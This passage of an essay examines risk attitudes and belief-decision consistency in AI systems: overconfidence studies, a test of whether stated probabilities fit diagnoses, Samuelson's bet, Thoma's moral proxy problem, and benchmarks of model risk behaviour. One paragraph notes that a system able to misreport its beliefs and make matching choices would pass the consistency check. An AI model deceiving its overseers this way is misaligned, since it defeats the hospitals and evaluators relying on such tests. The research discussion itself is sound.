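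An expected utility maximiser has a threshold, accepting contracts when its chance of success is above the threshold and declining them when it is below. The threshold can depend on its winnings so far, $w$. At the threshold $p_T(w)$ the two options are equally good, so

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1)+\big(1-p_T(w)\big)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

Let $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$. If a model with no winnings accepts contracts only when it states a probability of winning above 60 per cent, it is indifferent at 60 per cent, so 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × $u(-1)$ = 0 and $u(-1)$ = −1.5. Losing the first dollar is therefore one and a half times as bad as winning it is good. Repeating the calculation at other levels of winnings gives the whole utility function. Unlike the traveller's lottery, this method uses probabilities stated by the chooser.

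Thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. Every utility function rose with money, as it should, and implied risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions approximately maximised expected utility, given the chances the models themselves stated.

Every model overestimated its chances of success, and even after repeated failures the average estimate stayed above the true 50 per cent. At a stated chance of 80 per cent, the expected profit is 60 cents per contract, but at the true chance of 50 per cent it is zero. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates fell only somewhat, but it became much more selective, accepting about half the contracts by the fifth. Its profits rose mainly because it declined more contracts, since it got no better at telling which tasks it could do.

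Experience within a longer task didn't eliminate overconfidence either. Ten models worked through a set of about 500 software repairs and estimated their chance of success after every step. All were overconfident, and Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it provides little evidence about how well later models judge themselves.

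These models chose reasonably by their own estimates, as did the sailor who gave a rotten hull even odds, but unlike her, they kept their estimates high despite contrary evidence. An engineer who looked only at the money they lost might have tried to make them more cautious, when the fault lay mostly in their forecasts.

That diagnosis assumes that the stated chance guided the decision, and the experiment provides weaker evidence on this point. The model wrote its chance and then its decision in a single reply, so the decision may have followed the number only because the number was already there. In that case the number was still a cause of the decision, but the result doesn't show how the model would decide when nobody asks for one. A model that accepts almost everything can also satisfy the threshold measure easily, since a very low threshold fits whatever chances it states.

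### Asking for beliefs and decisions separately

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoided the first problem by asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. They gave four models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, or one of two sets of childhood conditions. A model stated the probability of the illness in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or declined to decide.

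They derived two conditions that the answers should meet. One is that the stated probability should reflect all the relevant information the model has extracted from the record. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If 30 per cent was its belief about each patient, the disease should be about equally common in both groups. If 45 per cent of the first group have it and only 20 per cent of the second, the model based its diagnoses partly on information that its stated probability did not reflect.

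All sixteen combinations of model and illness failed this condition. To see how serious the failures were, the researchers used the stated probabilities to predict who was ill, then added the decisions to see how much the predictions improved. The error fell by an average of 5 to 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and for OpenAI's GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, and by 15 per cent for Meta's Llama-4 Scout. For the better models, the stated probability captured most of the relevant information. A small failure needn't mean that a model is concealing anything. If it rounds its probabilities to the nearest ten per cent, or gives slightly different figures in different conversations, its decisions will contain some information that the figures don't.

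The other condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Nine of the sixteen combinations clearly met it. In six more, the data were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the probability rose. Llama-4 Scout's choices for childhood fever violated the condition.

Neither condition requires the researcher to guess the model's utilities or the model to choose the best option every time. Yamin and colleagues assume only that the utility of a diagnosis depends on whether the patient is ill and not on other details of the record; without this assumption, some utility function would fit any behaviour. They prove that a roughly rational agent who sincerely held the stated beliefs could have produced the answers if and only if the answers meet both conditions.

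A hospital could therefore detect a model whose stated probabilities don't fit its decisions, without examining its internals or agreeing on how bad a missed diagnosis is. Passing this test would justify concluding only that the model chooses as if it believed its stated probabilities, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows only that an agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. A system sophisticated enough to misreport its beliefs and make choices that fit the false reports would also pass.

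## Risky choices made on someone else's behalf

A model that reports its beliefs sincerely and acts on them may still choose differently from the person it works for. Two people can agree about every value and probability but make different choices because their attitudes to risk differ. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine two diners, Nate and Kate. Both would enjoy a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both put their chance of getting a table there at 50 per cent. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books a table at the mediocre place. An assistant that plans dinner for them also needs an attitude to risk, as does a car that chooses a lane, and someone has to decide whose attitude it should use.

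### Samuelson's bet

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Many people would answer the same way. A single bet gains $50 on average and loses money half the time. A hundred independent bets gain $5,000 on average. They lose money overall only if he wins 33 or fewer, because 34 wins bring in $6,800 and the other 66 bets cost $6,600. The chance of an overall loss is

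$$\frac{1}{2^{100}}\sum_{k=0}^{33}\binom{100}{k}\approx 0.0004$$

or about 0.04 per cent.

Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. After 99 bets he would want to skip the last one, so he would prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. An expected utility maximiser who would always refuse one bet must therefore refuse a hundred. The proof doesn't cover someone who would start accepting single bets after winning a few thousand dollars.

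### Two ways to represent caution

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives a medical example. One treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years. The other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18 years, and otherwise does not shorten it at all. If she would live for 20 more years without any such loss, the first treatment leaves her 18 years and the second leaves her 18.2 on average.

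Expected utility theory can represent her caution with a curved utility function, on which each additional year adds less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the years she has left, the treatments are worth

$$\sqrt{18}\approx 4.24\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\sqrt{20}+0.1\sqrt{2}\approx 4.17$$

and she should take the first.

But she might insist that every year is worth the same to her, and that she still doesn't want to risk losing 18 of them. On the as-if reading this is no problem, because the curve only summarises her choices. On the realist reading, utility measures how much she values the years, so her utility function must be a straight line, and expected utility theory requires her to take the second treatment.

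Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory keeps the straight line and adds a risk function $r$, which determines how much weight she gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If a gamble has two outcomes and the better one has probability $p$, its value is

$$REU=u(\text{worse})+r(p)\,\big[u(\text{better})-u(\text{worse})\big]$$

When $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have $r(p)=p^2$, which makes the second treatment worth 2 + 0.81 × 18 = 16.58 years to her, compared with 18 for the first.

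With this risk function, the value of a gamble is the average of the worse of two independent plays. Someone who uses it and values every dollar equally rates Samuelson's bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 dollars, so she refuses it. She accepts a package of a hundred bets, which she rates at about $4,150. Buchak's theory can therefore allow the choices of Samuelson's colleague, but only if he considers the bets together, because someone who applied the same function to each bet separately would refuse all hundred.

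A curved utility function explains refusals less well. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, only someone with total wealth below $200 would refuse the single bet.

### One rescue or a hundred

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that designers of autonomous machines face what she calls the moral proxy problem. Present machines can't bear moral responsibility, so she treats them as proxies that make decisions on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which people. A self-driving car could be a proxy for a "low-level" agent, such as its owner, or for a "high-level" agent, such as the designer or regulator who controls thousands of cars at once.

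Designers usually build an attitude to risk into such machines, though they rarely discuss it. They write an objective function, which scores outcomes, and then program or train the machine to maximise the expected score. If the score measures how good the outcomes are, the machine is risk neutral, meaning it chooses the option with the best average outcome, however widely the possible outcomes vary.

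Thoma gives the example of a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. A risk-neutral centre would choose the second, which saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma expects that many people would choose the first even after careful thought, and she considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral. A risk-neutral centre would still choose the second if the chance of saving three were only 34 per cent.

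Insisting on the safe option looks unreasonable when a designer must settle a hundred independent cases of this kind with one rule. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average. The second rule saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer rescues succeed, which has a 0.04 per cent chance, the same as the chance of a loss in Samuelson's hundred bets.

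Her other example is a car approaching a pedestrian who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing him. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Across 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7 per cent.

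Samuelson could accuse his colleague of inconsistency because the same man gave both answers. In Thoma's cases nobody is inconsistent, since the driver faces one choice and the designer faces thousands. The car still needs a single program, and Thoma concludes that designers must settle whose proxy a machine is before they can decide how it should treat risk. Either answer has serious drawbacks. Cars that copy a cautious driver's choices will almost certainly kill more people in total. If machines are risk-neutral, they will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain, and companies or governments will gain control over decisions that individuals used to make. Responsibility also becomes harder to divide, because an owner can fairly object to being blamed for a policy that makes sense only across a whole fleet. Thoma doesn't choose between the two answers, and allows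 elsewhere that the right one may vary with the context.

### Who gains and who loses

A reader of Thoma's work has objected that the low-level view may give no answer. If a person may reasonably go to either accident, imitating reasonable people doesn't determine where the machine should go. Thoma's chapter offers two solutions. Users could choose their own risk settings, or designers who don't know a user's attitude to risk could adopt the most cautious one that is still reasonable.

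The high-level view also has a weakness, because the figure of 0.04 per cent assumes independent rescues, and copies of one program tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that makes every rescue at the second kind of accident fail. The risky rule still saves about 142 people on average, but its chance of doing worse than the safe rule rises to slightly above 5 per cent. If all hundred outcomes depended on a single coin toss, the designer would face the original dilemma on a larger scale, with a choice between 100 lives for certain and an even chance of 300 or none. Opacity makes this more worrying, because designers who can't say how a network reaches its estimates can't easily rule out a shared flaw.

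It also matters who bears the risk. Suppose the first accident has one victim and the second has three, and none of us knows which of the four we might be. The safe rule gives each of us a 25 per cent chance of rescue, and the risky rule gives us 37.5 per cent. Even a very cautious person should want the risky rule, because she will either live or die and it gives her a better chance of living. The safe rule reflects the rescuer's caution about how many people are saved.

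The aggregate view is convincing for public safety, where a policy improves everyone's chances beforehand, but much less so for advice about one person's savings. If 100,000 customers each take Samuelson's bet once on a firm's recommendation, the firm can be almost certain that they will gain about $5 million in total. But about half of them will lose $100, and other customers' winnings do not compensate them. As Thoma recognises, a customer who will take many such bets over her life does have her own reason to be nearly risk neutral about each.

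### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with a grant from OpenAI, describe two models of how an AI system could relate to its user. The systems they consider carry out complex tasks with little supervision. A proxy agent reproduces the user's attitude to risk. The developers of an off-the-shelf tool instead set its attitude to risk, or restrict it to a narrow range, in a way they expect to produce good outcomes. Kate's proxy would book the mediocre restaurant and Nate's would try the new one, but a tool might book the same restaurant for both.

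People who act for others already differ in how far they follow a client's wishes. A personal assistant mostly follows them, while professional rules limit what a lawyer may do for a client.

The tool model resembles Thoma's high-level view, but it doesn't imply risk neutrality. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that developers might make a tool more cautious than its average user because a reckless system could expose them to legal and moral liability. They also show that strict neutrality rules out little. An even chance of winning 10 or losing 1 has an expected utility of 4.5, and so does an even chance of winning 1,000,010 or losing 1,000,001. A neutral tool would be indifferent between them. A proxy for a reckless user might prefer the second, even if other people would have to cover the loss. Some limits on risk therefore seem necessary under either model.

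A proxy also needs to learn its user's attitude to risk. Developers could have it imitate her past behaviour, take instructions from her or build a model of her preferences. Questionnaires are a weak basis for this, because people's choices between hypothetical gambles don't reliably predict their real choices, and different ways of asking give inconsistent results.

Philosophers also disagree about whether someone choosing for another person must adopt that person's attitude to risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* argues that the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. Buchak thinks it is a way of pursuing one's ends, while H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley think people can value chances for their own sake. Suppose a doctor gives the patient the second treatment when she would have picked the first, and she loses no years of life. In Buchak's view she got everything she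 wanted, but in Stefánsson and Bradley's view she lost a security that mattered to her, so the doctor had a reason to defer to her.

Respect for a patient's autonomy might be a reason to defer to her attitude to risk, whichever theory of that attitude is correct. However, the attitude might matter no more than a habit of picking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, and a friend who picks the right-hand one doesn't wrong someone with that habit. This comparison seems too dismissive for large risks, because a patient can reasonably want a say in whether to risk losing 18 years of life, whichever theory is correct.

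### Measuring and training attitudes to risk

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the risk attitudes of nine language models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They asked each model to choose between a gamble with two equally likely outcomes and a certain amount, and varied the certain amount to find where the model switched. In one test the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, so it was worth 10 on average. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The last figure counts as risk neutral, because a model that prefers the gamble to 9 certain tokens but not to 10 has a switching point of about 9.5.

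The researchers then told the models who would receive the tokens. When the recipient was a person or another AI, the model had to estimate what that recipient would prefer. The table gives the switching points for six of the nine models, and a lower number means more caution.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
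| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. Most people are risk averse, so a proxy should choose this way when it knows nothing about its user. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, behaved more like risk-neutral tools.

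Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are closer to neutral because they calculate each option's average value and choose the higher one. Older models also came closer to neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the options together, which makes the calculation easier. But models that were neutral about tokens weren't always neutral about money. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to accepting a certain sum about 8 per cent below the average. Claude Sonnet 5 went from accepting 10 per cent less than the average to accepting 24 per cent less, so it would trade an even chance of $5 million or $15 million for a certain $7.6 million. A firm that tested Claude Sonnet 5 only on small sums would underestimate its caution with large ones.

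Realistic descriptions changed some models' behaviour too. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen scenarios, while most of the other models stayed close to neutral in most scenarios. In one scenario, a teachers' pension fund could take a guaranteed return or an even chance of 12 or 2 per cent a year. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 6 per cent. It wrote that the gamble had the higher average return but that a shortfall would harm pensioners more than a surplus would help them.

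Other studies find that models have attitudes to risk, though not always the ones a proxy would need. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes each model with two numbers, one for how strongly it responds to rising risk and one for how cautious or bold it generally is. It argues that these attitudes are stable and differ between models. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two models predict people's answers to a survey about risk. Both models were more risk averse than the people, and their predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English. An assistant might therefore treat the same user differently depending on the language she writes in.

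Developers can also deliberately train a model's attitude to risk. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used character training, which teaches a model a described trait, to make Qwen and Gemma models more risk averse. The models were also more cautious in situations unlike those in training, and the amount of training text mattered far more than any other feature of the method. The models had between 9 and 31 billion weights, so larger models may respond differently. The study leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent.

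### Attitudes that nobody chose

Thoma asks which attitude to risk a designer should choose, but a language model may have one that nobody chose. Its training maximised an expected score, which is risk neutral about the score itself, but the score could still reward cautious answers. If the people who rated its answers liked prudent financial advice, the model may have learned to be risk averse about a client's savings. That attitude might differ from both the client's and the developer's.

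Observers have to infer an opaque system's attitude to risk from its choices, and the same choices can have more than one explanation. A model that prefers the first treatment might have the square-root utility function, or it might have a straight-line one and the risk function $p^2$. Reducing the stakes would show which it has. Suppose one treatment means a certain loss of two days and the other a 10 per cent chance of losing 18 days. The square-root curve is almost straight over so few days, so a model with that curve takes the gamble. A model with the risk function still chooses the certain loss, because its attitude to risk doesn't depend on the size of the stakes.

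Neither explanation fits the measured models well. With a fixed risk function and a straight utility function, a model would give up the same percentage at every scale, but the percentages rose with the stakes. A curved utility function for wealth could produce the rise, but it doesn't easily explain why Opus 5 gave up about 5 per cent even on a gamble between $5 and $15. With logarithmic utility, that much caution would make sense only for someone who owned about $15. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate attitudes to risk from the declining value of extra money. They also acknowledge that they tested only even chances, so their results are a poor guide to how a model would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

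A client who wants to know how an assistant will handle her retirement savings would do better to test it than to ask it, using sums of that size, her own language and a description of her actual circumstances. Opus 5's explanation of its pension choice gives a good argument for choosing cautiously, but the researchers warn that it may not describe what produced the choice.

### When a person's values leave the choice open

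Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that even an assistant that knew everything about its user's values and attitude to risk couldn't settle a choice that those values left open. He assumes a rational user and an AI system that draws the right conclusions from whatever data exist, so his argument doesn't depend on the faults of present models.

In what he calls easy choices, the user could in principle rank the options herself. AI can help by finding more options or giving her better probabilities, as a good weather forecast does for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

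He takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea that the best options in a hard choice are "on a par", meaning that the user can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. His example is someone who must choose between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. If her existing reasons don't settle the choice, she can create a new reason for one career by committing to it. Talking to a language model may help her find a reason she endorses. If she simply does what it suggests, she has no more reason of her own for the choice than if she had tossed a coin.

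A transformative choice involves an experience that a person can't evaluate until she has had it, and that may change what she values. The philosopher L. A. Paul made such choices a topic of debate, and the standard example is becoming a parent. An AI system could try to predict how a person would value parenthood by studying her messages and comparing her with parents who were once like her. Villiger replies that the prediction would rest either on other people's experience of parenthood or on her own values about other things. Other people's utilities aren't enough by themselves, because nothing determines how their scales compare with hers.

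Villiger's last argument proves less than he claims. Suppose nine in ten parents who were like her before they had children wished they had stayed childless, and nine in ten similar people without children were glad not to have them. She could use this evidence without a common scale, because each person is comparing two lives of their own. It would give her a strong reason not to have children, even though she couldn't know what parenthood would be like for her. The sailor who had never lived on a boat was in a similar position when she assigned a number to a year at sea. Villiger could reply that such evidence makes the choice easy, but then his conclusion would be nearly true by definition.

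His argument is stronger if nine in ten people in each group are glad of what they did. She can then expect to approve of whichever life she chooses, but more data wouldn't settle how much weight to give the values she would have afterwards.

His claim about hard choices is more convincing. Villiger notes that a system can hardly detect parity from past behaviour, because someone who has committed to tennis over football acts just like someone who always preferred tennis. He therefore suggests programming systems to flag choices where parity is likely. An assistant could also ask her whether a slightly higher salary for physicians would settle her choice. If it wouldn't, she may have the kind of preferential gap that Thornley wants to build into machines.

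Attitudes to risk can leave a choice open in the same way. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a proposal by Jacob Nebel and Buchak that when reasonable attitudes to risk favor different gambles, there is no fact about which gamble is better for the patient. A patient who has never thought about such risks may not have a settled preference between 18 years for certain and an average of 18.2. An assistant that recommends the second treatment because its average is higher has added an attitude to risk that she never expressed. It could instead give her the figures and ask how she feels about a one-in-ten chance of losing 18 years.
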